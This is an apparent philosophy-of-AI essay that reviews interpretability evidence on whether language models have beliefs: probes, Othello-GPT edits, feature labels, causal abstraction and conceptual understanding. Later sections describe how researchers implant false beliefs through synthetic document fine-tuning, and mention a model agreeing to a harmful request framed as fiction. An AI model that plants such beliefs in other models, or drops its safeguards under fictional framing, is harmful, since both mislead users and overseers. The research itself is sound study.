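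They also compare their requirements with Harding's conditions for representation. Their accuracy requirement corresponds to her information condition, and their use requirement to her use condition. They regard her misrepresentation condition as redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. Coherence and uniformity have no counterpart in her account, which concerns properties such as whether a noun is singular. A state can represent a noun as singular without standing in logical relations to anything else. Coherence is therefore added when the standard is applied to beliefs rather than to representations in general, which means that the leading representational standard for belief already includes an inferential requirement.

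A defender of the representational criterion could reply that coherence is only evidence of content. If two thermometers agree, they are probably both measuring temperature, but their agreement isn't what makes them measure it. Similarly, a negation test helps rule out that a direction represents association, but a direction that represents truth does so because of the information it carries and how the model uses it. The history of the probes gives this reply some support. Levinstein and Herrmann measured accuracy on negated sentences, not agreement between pairs of readings. A probe that classified every sentence correctly would automatically be coherent, since truths are consistent with one another. With labels for a wide enough range of sentences, researchers could in principle test only accuracy.

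The reply is less convincing for false beliefs. Suppose a probe classifies "Chicago is in Canada" as true. The model may believe it, or the probe may have made a mistake, and a test of accuracy counts both as errors. If other readings indicate that Chicago is in the same country as Toronto and is not in the United States, a false belief is the better explanation. If every related reading instead places Chicago in the United States, it is hard to see what would make the state behind the one odd reading a belief about where Chicago is. A function-based theory could still count that state as a misrepresentation, because its function is to mark truths and it has marked a falsehood, but being in that state would be very unlike believing that Chicago is in Canada.

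Herrmann and Levinstein seem to agree that some coherence is part of having beliefs. They cite Donald Davidson and David Lewis, for whom coherence is a precondition of attributing any beliefs at all, and say that their own requirement has a similar role. Coherence can be part of having beliefs without determining what those beliefs are about. Farquhar and colleagues' proof shows that consistency under negation cannot determine this, and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even the full laws of probability would not separate truth from every other property. Defenders of the inferential criterion face the same difficulty if they consider only formal logic. They need material inferences, and perhaps links to perception and action, to distinguish what the model believes from what Alice believes.

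Coherence between readings also doesn't show that a model makes inferences. The readings for "Tibbles is a cat" and "Tibbles is an animal" might both indicate truth because both sentences appeared in the model's training text, even if the model doesn't treat one as a reason for the other. To test for inference, a researcher could tell the model that Tibbles is in fact a toy and check which readings change. The readings for "Tibbles is an animal" and "Tibbles needs feeding" should fall, while the reading for "Paris is in France" should stay the same. Experiments with implanted facts, which are usually false claims that researchers train a model to accept, allow a similar test on a larger scale.

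## Evidence from changing a model's features

A probe can recover some information about the input even from a network with random weights, where no later layer has been trained to use it. A successful probe therefore does not show that a model uses that information, so researchers also intervene on the model to test whether it does.

Beckmann and Queloz explain the reasoning with a story by the computer scientist Kenneth Li. Two friends play the board game Othello beside a window and call out their moves. A crow that can hear them but cannot see the board starts calling moves too, and these are nearly always legal. On its perch, the friends find a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches the board. The grid might be a by-product that the crow doesn't use to choose its moves. But if the friends rearrange the seeds and the crow returns and calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement,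 it must be using the seeds.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The crow stands for Othello-GPT, the small network from which probes could read the state of the board. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so knowing which squares are full is not enough to work out which moves are legal.

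Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "E3, D3, C5". Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy on data with no games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's top prediction was still illegal 0.02% of the time.

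Li and colleagues edited the board by choosing a square and adjusting the activation in small steps until the probe classified that square as black instead of white. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also receive information that the first edit leaves unchanged. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If that board allowed eight moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missing. The edits reduced the average number of such errors from 2.7 to about 0.1. They worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would have had no way to handle those boards.

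### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues could read the colours accurately only with nonlinear probes, which combine the numbers in an activation in complicated ways and might compute part of the answer themselves. Linear probes, which only score an activation along a direction, got at least 20% of squares wrong. The network therefore seemed not to store the board as directions.

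In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes on the same network to classify discs as "mine" (belonging to the player whose turn it is) or "yours", rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%.

A little algebra shows how the choice of categories can matter so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *p* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when *m* and *p* are equal. Suppose the activation has one direction for *m* and another for *p*. A linear probe can only compute *am* + *bp* + *c*, for some fixed numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and report "black" if the result is positive. It would have to satisfy four conditions:

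- Black disc, black's turn (*m* = 1, *p* = 1): *a* + *b* + *c* > 0
- Black disc, white's turn (*m* = −1, *p* = −1): −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0
- White disc, white's turn (*m* = 1, *p* = −1): *a* − *b* + *c* < 0
- White disc, black's turn (*m* = −1, *p* = 1): −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0

Adding the two conditions for black discs gives *c* > 0, and adding the two for white discs gives *c* < 0, so no linear probe can reliably tell black discs from white ones. A linear probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of all squares. If it guessed the colours of the rest, it would be right about 76% of the time, close to the accuracy researchers found.

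*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that "mine" and "yours" are also the more natural categories for the task. The rule for legal moves depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent, so a network that uses these categories can apply the same rule on every turn. The categories also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the "mine" direction to the activations, without adjusting them in small steps, and the predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average.

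But edits based on black and white had worked almost equally well. On any one turn the two kinds of label are interchangeable, since making a disc "mine" on black's turn makes it black, so a single successful edit cannot show which kind the state represents. The evidence for "mine" is that one direction works on every turn, while an edit that makes a disc black has to push in opposite directions on black's and white's turns. Researchers discovered this only because someone thought to try categories like "mine". "Belongs to the player whose turn it is" would be more accurate than "mine", because the network predicts moves for both players and isn't on either side.

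### Labels based on inputs and labels based on outputs

In Othello, researchers could list the possible states of a square before looking for them. They have no such list for a large language model, which may have millions of features, so they usually have another model label the features. In the standard, input-centred method, researchers give the labelling model the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and it summarises what they have in common.

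Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared this method with two output-centred ones. One amplifies the feature while the model processes random text, and records which tokens become more or less likely to come next. The other takes the calculation that the model uses to turn its last activation into next-token scores and applies it directly to the feature's direction, without running the model. In both cases the labelling model summarises the resulting list of tokens.

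A label based on the text that activates a feature can be quite different from one based on the effect of amplifying it. One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. Together, the two labels suggest that the feature is about trade wars, bidding wars and similar conflicts, which would not have been clear from either label alone.

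Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave each feature label an input test and an output test. For the input test, a model used the label to write sentences that should activate the feature, and the label passed if they activated it more than neutral sentences did. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random features, and a judge model tried to pick out the text that matched the label, which it would do a third of the time by guessing. On individual neurons in a Llama model, input-centred labels passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% to 74% for output-centred labels. Output-centred labels did better on the output test for one group of features from Gemma 2, passing 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 49% for input-centred labels. Labels that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

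The researchers also took 100 features whose labels had passed both tests and compared each feature's two labels by hand. The labels were similar for only 41% of the features. For 23%, the output-centred label was a more general version of the other. For another 23%, the two labels made sense together, as with trade wars, and for 13% they had no clear connection.

These methods correspond to the two conditions that many theories place on representation. An input-centred label describes what information a feature carries, and an output-centred label describes part of how the model uses it. One method might label the cat feature from earlier sections "cats and foxes at dusk", while the other might label it "cats".

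A label can pass some tests of what information a feature carries and fail others. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt". The label "belt" seems to fit because the passages that activate the feature most all contain the word. But when a model uses the label to write new sentences, it produces sentences about belts that do not activate the feature. Puri and colleagues test labels on both natural and newly written text, and separately test whether changing the feature produces more text about the concept. Suppose 10% of the model's continuations mention belts when the feature is switched off, and the share reaches at most 55% when the feature is amplified. The score is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5. Puri and colleagues warn that a label may do very well on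 newly written text even if the feature has no causal role.

### How far the two directions come apart

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference between what activates a feature and what it does. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. They then found the token that activated the feature most strongly in each of up to 100 sentences. The input score is the share of these activating tokens that are also on the list:

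S_in = (activating tokens on the list) / (all activating tokens)

For the output score, they amplified the feature after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at the listed token that the model now ranked highest. If its probability is *p*, its rank is *r* and the vocabulary contains V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) × p

and the output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without. If amplification raised "hair" from almost zero to first place with a probability of 0.8, the score would be about 0.8.

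One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma model responded to the word "primary". It had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the last word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

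This difference was typical. Across two Gemma models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Features in the layers between had low scores on both. Features with high scores on both were rare, and amplifying them often produced words from further down their lists that are merely associated with the top words. One such feature had "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it made a model write "lenses" repeatedly, which looks like association rather than inference.

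Researchers who want to steer a model should therefore choose features by their effects. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with very high output scores, listed tokens appeared about twice as often in the steered text. They also report a nearly threefold improvement over an earlier study's scores on a standard test of steering. Compared with their own results without the filter, the gain was smaller, from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Simply asking the model to write about the concept scored 1.07.

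The scores exaggerate the difference between the information a feature carries and how the model uses it. A feature that fired on descriptions of cats that never name the animal would have a low input score if the words that activated it, such as "whiskers", were not on its list. A feature in an early layer may act by activating features in later layers, and this need not make any particular word more likely straight away. The use condition concerns all of this later processing, but an output-centred label covers only its most visible effects.

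### What an intervention establishes

Researchers often infer that a model represents honesty because amplifying a feature makes the model write about honesty. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this inference needs more evidence. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme for separating claims about correlations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Their main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

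| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model will refuse. | Refusal can be read from this layer. | The model represents refusal here. |
| Changing the activations changes how often it refuses. | This change affects refusal under the conditions tested. | This is the mechanism behind refusal, and it will work on new kinds of request. |
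| For one prompt, a different activation would have led to refusal. | The change would have worked on that prompt. | The same change would work on other prompts. |

An intervention can also show that a state is sufficient for an effect without showing that it is necessary. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed its moves as expected. The network seems to have more than one way of choosing moves, so editing one of them can change the moves even though the network does not always depend on it.

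This complicates two common descriptions of the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as finding that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the edits that the board state causally determines the outputs. Both descriptions are reasonable for the first half of a game, but in the second half the board state may be only one of several causes of the outputs.

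Joshi and colleagues call a direction that steers a model a control handle. It may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Amplifying the direction makes these problems more likely because it often pushes activations far beyond their usual range. To show that the model itself represents the concept, researchers would need evidence that the direction works in new settings, affects little besides the concept, and combines properly with the rest of the model's processing. In a pilot survey of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary, in which words such as "encodes" may or may not imply a causal role, and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

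### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can get stronger evidence by predicting the effects of many interventions from a single account of what the network is computing. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. If one pair is two diamonds and the other is a smiling face and a frowning face, the answer is "no" because only the diamonds match.

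A simple algorithm solves it with three variables:

- B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and otherwise 0.
- B₂ is 1 if the second pair matches, and otherwise 0.
- C, the answer, is 1 for "yes" if B₁ = B₂, and otherwise 0 for "no".

To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher picks out the part of its activations that might correspond to B₂. They run the network on two diamonds and two smiling faces, and save that part. Then they run it on the original puzzle and paste in the saved part. In the algorithm, changing B₂ from 0 to 1 would make it equal to B₁ and change the answer to "yes". If the network's answer changes as well, and keeps matching the algorithm for other puzzles and other variables, then the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues write the requirement as

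τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and ω(*i*) is the change to H that matches a change *i* to L. Making change *i* in L and then translating the result with τ must give the same answer as making change ω(*i*) in H.

Networks trained on this puzzle implement the algorithm, but no group of neurons corresponds to B₂. To find B₂, researchers had to rotate the space of activations so that they were working with directions instead of individual neurons.

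This naturally suggests that the part of the network corresponding to B₂ represents that the two faces match, because B₂ has that role in the algorithm. That part's state carries information about whether the faces match, and the network uses it to reach an answer. The state can also be wrong. If an unusual pair of faces that don't match puts the network into the state it normally uses for matching faces, and it gives the wrong answer, it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented the faces as matching.

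However, a researcher could write a second algorithm that is identical except that its B₂ is also 1 for that unusual pair. The second algorithm matches the network perfectly, and under it, the state means "these faces match or are that unusual pair", which is true of the pair. This is the disjunction problem again, as in "cat or fox at dusk". To count the response as an error, the researcher has to prefer the first algorithm even though it fits the network less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest possible reasons, such as that it is simpler, predicts more, or describes what the network moves towards as its mistakes are corrected. These are good reasons, but they depend on more than the network's current causal structure.

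A 2025 theorem by Sutter and others raises a more general problem. If researchers can use any translation between a network and an algorithm, however complicated, then under fairly weak conditions every network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for it. If a state's content depended on its role in an algorithm, the state could then have almost any content. The translations the theorem relies on are very hard to find in practice, and allowing only simple ones, such as rotations, rules most of them out. But Geiger and colleagues regard the right restriction as an open question, and think it depends on the system and on what researchers want to explain.

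Their own answer is to test new inputs. A child who uses the simple algorithm to solve the puzzle with shapes and faces should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. A child who fails with the arrows may have represented matching faces, but not matching in general. The same test applies to a network, and it is a much better guide to representational content than how well an algorithm fits the cases researchers used to find it.

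### Is a causal role an inferential role?

In Othello, the effect of an edit depends on the rest of the board. Changing one disc from "yours" to "mine" may make a move legal if there is another disc to trap and an empty square beyond it, and may make no difference otherwise. This is much closer to inference than the model's repetition of "lenses". Nanda and colleagues describe their edits as changing the network's "belief state". There is some support for this description, because the state for a square, unlike a cat feature, has a whole proposition as its content, for example that the disc on E6 belongs to the player whose turn it is. That proposition can be false, and the network uses it to predict moves.

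Block describes inferential roles as patterns of cause and effect in reasoning. On his account, the state for E6 would have at least a small inferential role, because together with the states for other squares it supports some conclusions about which moves are legal and rules out others. It does nothing else, whereas a person who learns that a disc has changed colour can also work out who is ahead or realise that they misheard a move. Othello-GPT outputs only moves, and nobody has tested whether it distinguishes believing that a disc is on E6 from supposing it. The state that corresponds to B₂ in the puzzle has an even smaller role, not much larger than that of a single logic gate.

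Brandom would also require the system to treat one claim as a reason for another and to be answerable for its mistakes. A causal diagram does not show whether it meets these requirements. Geiger and colleagues take no position on whether content consists only of causal role. Causal abstraction can still help apply the inferential criterion by showing which internal states produce a pattern of inferences. It cannot show that the pattern amounts to reasoning unless the algorithm that researchers match to the network is itself an algorithm for reasoning about the subject.

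### From features to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think the evidence already supports attributing a kind of understanding to language models. They start with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to the bridge in many languages and in pictures. Those responses alone were not enough evidence, because a feature for bridges or famous landmarks would also have produced them. But this feature responded most strongly only to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to similar bridges. When it was amplified, the model named this specific bridge in answer to a question about which food at McDonald's had the most calories. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model had unified many descriptions of the bridge under something like a concept.

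Beckmann and Queloz also appeal to connections between features. When a feature is active, some layers of a model add related ones, so a feature for cats might bring in features for mammals and fur. They compare this to the view that nobody grasps the concept of a bachelor without connecting it to being unmarried, and cite inferentialists such as Brandom and Block. Beckmann and Queloz hold that models reach a further level of understanding when they connect features into facts about the world or keep track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does.

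The highest level is understanding a principle. Their best example is a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 55 + 71 = 13. The network quickly memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose sharply to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add the rotations. The researchers then disabled the part of the network that did this at different points in training, and separately disabled everything else, to measure how well each worked alone. This is unusually good evidence, because the interventions support the claim that the network uses a specific algorithm, and that algorithm explains why it succeeds on examples it has never seen.

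The argument is weaker for concepts such as *cat*. If a cat feature activates a mammal feature, it would presumably do so for "Tibbles is not a cat" as well as for "Tibbles is a cat", so the connection is a link between topics and not yet an inference from one claim to another. The answer about McDonald's is also an odd sign of conceptual understanding, since someone who understood what the bridge was would not offer it as food. The answer shows that the feature affects the output, but what activates the feature is better evidence that it is about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model's understanding would be very different from a person's, partly because models often use several mechanisms in parallel for one task.

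### Computation without explicit features

Much of this research assumes that researchers could understand a model by listing its features. The strongest version of this assumption is that everything a model computes consists of operations on directions, each with a meaning people can understand on its own. There is plenty of evidence that models represent some things as directions, but much less that they represent everything this way.

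A counter that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step has a definite role in the computation but doesn't represent anything in the input or output, so a label based on either would not describe it well. A longer list of features may not help either. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A sparse autoencoder with a large enough dictionary could instead find nine features, one for each combination, such as "red square". That list would hide how the model combines colours and shapes.

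Long before language models, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a deeper objection to the idea that a system must explicitly represent everything it knows. A chess player might have an internal picture of the board, but something still has to use that picture to choose a move. If the player consulted another representation, such as a written rule for how knights move, something would have to read and apply the rule. At some point the system must simply be disposed to act in the right way. Dennett called this kind of knowledge tacit.

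A chess program such as AlphaZero can prefer one move to another because it has searched many continuations and found that the first move tends to turn out better. The preference is real and well founded, but the program may have no state that represents the reason for it. Likewise, bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without internally representing reproduction as a goal.

If language models have tacit knowledge, the representational criterion could miss some of their beliefs, at least when it requires a separate state for each one. The inferential criterion avoids this problem because it depends only on which conclusions the model draws and which it gives up. The problem matters to auditors because a model could consistently mislead people without having any feature for deception, and an auditor who searched its features would find no such feature to amplify or remove.

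## Evidence from what models infer: applying concepts and drawing consequences

A model could know something without having a separate feature for it, but the knowledge should still affect the conclusions it draws. Researchers can test this by checking how the model connects one claim to others. If a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should conclude that the tower is in Italy and reject the claim that it is in France. It should also accept some things as reasons for the belief, such as a map of Rome that shows the tower. A similar test for concepts checks whether a model that can define a concept can also apply it.

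### Defining a concept and applying it

GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when asked to complete a poem with that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it said the words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, name this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

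Their argument starts from exams. A few questions are enough to test whether a person understands haiku, because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines should have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues describe an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels each possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is *f\**. A keystone, S, is a minimal set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation can answer correctly. A model has Potemkin understanding if

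f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

The model passes a test that would establish understanding in a person, then makes mistakes that no person who passed would make.

To find out how common this is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to classify examples, write their own, and edit examples so that they fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. On concepts they had defined correctly, the models still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They misclassified about 28% of the examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the errors so that guessing scores 1.

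One objection is that a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding even in a person. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried a stricter keystone, which also required several correct classifications, and found that models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. Another objection is that people might fail these tasks too. Students often recite a definition and then misapply it, and some of the tasks seem hard, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but a measured error rate for people would be much more convincing.

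The researchers also asked each model to write an example or non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether the result fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. Its failures therefore look more like a stable misunderstanding, or a lack of skill at the tasks, than like conflicting ideas of a concept. On the inferential criterion, a model with a stable misunderstanding may have a concept that differs from ours, while a model that keeps contradicting itself has a weaker claim to any settled concept.

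Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That goes beyond their evidence, which covers only outputs. A model could have one good representation of rhyme and fail to use it when choosing the last word of a line. To test for this, a researcher could train a probe to detect whether two words rhyme and check whether it is right when the model writes the wrong word.

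A further test, using questions generated by the models themselves, found that models disagreed with their own expected grades about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice its errors. But some disagreements could have causes other than misunderstanding. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that two people were third cousins and then did not agree with its own answer. It may have understood what a cousin is but miscounted the generations. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current models.

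### Editing a single fact

Early research on changing a model's beliefs aimed to find where the model stored a fact and overwrite it. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a method called causal tracing. To trace the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it again with random noise added to the words "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer predicts "Paris", and restores the saved activations a few at a time to see which ones make it predict "Paris" again. The most effective ones tended to be in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

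Meng and colleagues then changed the weights in one of those layers so that the activation for "Eiffel Tower" would retrieve "Rome". Some of the model's other answers changed to match. For example, when asked how to get to the tower, it could give directions to Rome. But the edit worked in only one direction, because a question about the landmarks of Rome starts from the activation for "Rome", and the edit had not changed what that activation retrieves.

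If an edit places the tower in Rome, the model should also place it in Italy and say that people nearby mostly speak Italian. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these related changes ripple effects. They built a test of such effects, covering facts up to about two steps from the edit, and found that the leading editing methods often failed to produce consistent changes.

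These results clearly show the difference between the two criteria. Causal tracing finds activations that carry information about the tower's location and that the model uses to name the city, which is the sort of evidence the representational criterion requires. But if an edited model says "Rome" and still reasons as if the tower were in France, the edit has changed the model's answer but few of the inferences that should follow from it.

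It is not always clear what should follow from an edit, though. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome does not specify whether someone moved it there or Gustave Eiffel originally built it there, and these two possibilities have different consequences for the history of Paris.

### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, deal with this problem by writing several paragraphs about a world in which the false claim is true, including its background and some of its implications. A language model then turns this description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mix these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the target model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, to predict the text. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, resembles the way models first learn most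 facts.

They implanted 24 false claims of four kinds:

- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Earlier events that the training data contradicts, such as Kansas voters approving a 2022 amendment to remove abortion protections. (They rejected it.)
- Subtle falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
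- Egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

For comparison, they tried 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one. They also tried AlphaEdit, a more recent method of direct editing, after breaking each description into single-sentence facts. They then measured what they call belief depth: whether the model uses the claim in related reasoning, maintains it under scrutiny and challenge, and represents it the way it represents genuine knowledge.

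To test related reasoning, the researchers gave models tasks that depended on a claim without mentioning it. One false claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believed this should set a higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven. It should also give a different estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompted models and models trained on documents generally reasoned from the implanted claims, although both did less well with egregious claims. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not reason from the implanted claims.

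Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Variety made little difference when they asked models about the claim directly, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at using it in related reasoning. A model can therefore learn to state a claim without learning much of its inferential role, and direct questions alone are not enough to establish whether it has learned that role.

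However, the model may have memorized some of the apparent inferences. The training documents describe implications of the false claim as well as the claim itself, so a model that mentions worn-out ovens might be repeating a document. A stricter test would remove every mention of a chosen consequence from the documents and check whether the model still infers it.

### Challenges and contradictions

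Document training and prompting produced different results in tests of robustness. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the errors in text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against it. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while models trained on documents usually kept it, except for some egregious claims. More time to reason made little difference, and models switched sides during their reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

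Part of believing something is recognising what would rule it out, so the inferential criterion does not require a model to keep a claim at all costs. When Slocum and colleagues pointed out facts that contradicted an implanted claim, models often replied vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding, and kept both the claim and the facts. The researchers count this as robustness. It may show that the claim is firmly in place, but it also shows that the model does not treat incompatible claims as incompatible.

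A detailed account of the truth, presented as a web search result, substantially reduced belief in the implanted claims. But search results supporting the falsehood persuaded the original model about as strongly, so the reduction is not good evidence that the models respond to reasons. The models seem to give great weight to any authoritative text they are shown.

Slocum and colleagues also trained models on documents labelled as false. Each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. Models could spot the notice when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but training still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as it did without the notice. The credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference. So the implanted claims had many of the right consequences, but the models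 had not acquired them by weighing evidence. People also absorb many beliefs without weighing evidence, but they can usually see that a discredited source is a reason for doubt. To test whether models can see this too, a researcher could show a trained model the labelled documents, explain that they were the only source of its claim, and check whether it withdraws the claim.

### Where the two criteria disagree

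For the internal measure, Slocum and colleagues first used a standard truth probe, trained on general knowledge. They counted a claim as implanted if the probe classified it as true and the correct version as false. They then ran a more demanding test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 60 subjects: 20 on which they had implanted a false claim, 20 on which they had implanted a true one, and 20 they had left alone. They trained an "adversarial" probe on 59 of the subjects to separate claims that were actually true from those that were actually false, and tested it on the remaining one. If the probe could pick out an implanted falsehood, the model represented it differently from genuine knowledge.

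| Implanted claim | Used in related reasoning | Survives challenge | Standard probe | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent events, by documents | Yes | Yes | Mostly reads as true | Misses all the later events and three of five earlier ones |
| Subtle falsehoods, by documents | Yes | Mostly | Mostly reads as true | Detects |
| Egregious falsehoods, by documents | Less often | Often not | Less often reads as true | Detects |
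| Claims in a prompt | Mostly | Often not | Mostly reads as true | Detects |

The criteria agree about the two extreme cases. Plausible events implanted by documents look like beliefs on nearly every test, and egregious falsehoods look much less like beliefs on all of them. The criteria disagree about claims introduced by prompting if the standard probe is the only internal evidence, because the probe classifies these claims as true but the model abandons them when challenged. This fits the earlier finding that probe results can change with the role a model is playing in a conversation.

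Subtle falsehoods produce the opposite disagreement. The models reason with them and defend them, but the adversarial probe still distinguishes them from true statements. Slocum and colleagues take a high error rate on these probes as a sign of genuine belief, but they are rightly more cautious about treating detection as a sign of disbelief. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words for surprise, and the probe relied partly on features for what is normal or hypothetical, so it may have detected traces of the training documents that have no effect on what the model treats as true. An intervention could help test this. If shifting activations along the probe's direction made the model retract its claim about Roman concrete, the difference the probe detects would matter to what the model believes. If nothing changed, the model's behaviour would be better evidence of its beliefs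 than the probe.

### Belief and pretence

A model that is pretending to believe something can draw the right conclusions from it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* demonstrates this with the false claim that honey spoils quickly. When simply prompted to pretend the claim was true, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on four measures from earlier work on synthetic documents, including open questions and a choice between the true and false versions.

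One reply is that a test can be sound when nobody is trying to game it, and that models usually answer straightforward questions with what they believe. The essay accepts this for ordinary use, but warns that researchers who keep adjusting a training method to raise its score may end up teaching models to pretend. It therefore suggests testing beliefs whose consequences conflict with another of the model's goals. A model that is only pretending to believe bleach is a good sports drink should stop pretending when a user is about to drink some. But in the essay's experiment, even the model trained on documents mostly failed to recommend bleach. A commenter suggested that this model had not learned the claim very well.

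Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test with clearer results. When a false answer would have caused real harm, models told to pretend mostly stopped giving it, while models trained on documents were much more likely to keep giving it, at least for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff. This is strong evidence against pretence in those cases, for the same reason that advice about a heat lamp would be better evidence than a story that Tibbles is a reptile. The test is not conclusive, because models do not always drop a role when it becomes harmful. The essay describes DeepSeek-R1 agreeing to a harmful request in a scenario that it described as fictional in its reasoning.

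### Believing whatever the prompt says

Document training requires a separate run for each set of claims. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim in tags before each document, and then tested it on claims it had never seen. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A model that believes this should give a high elevation for Canada's capital and object to a question about ferries that assumes New York is on the Atlantic coast.

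A response counted as showing belief if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, the model came close to models trained separately on each claim, except for events after the cutoff. But it was more likely to abandon the claims when a user pushed back.

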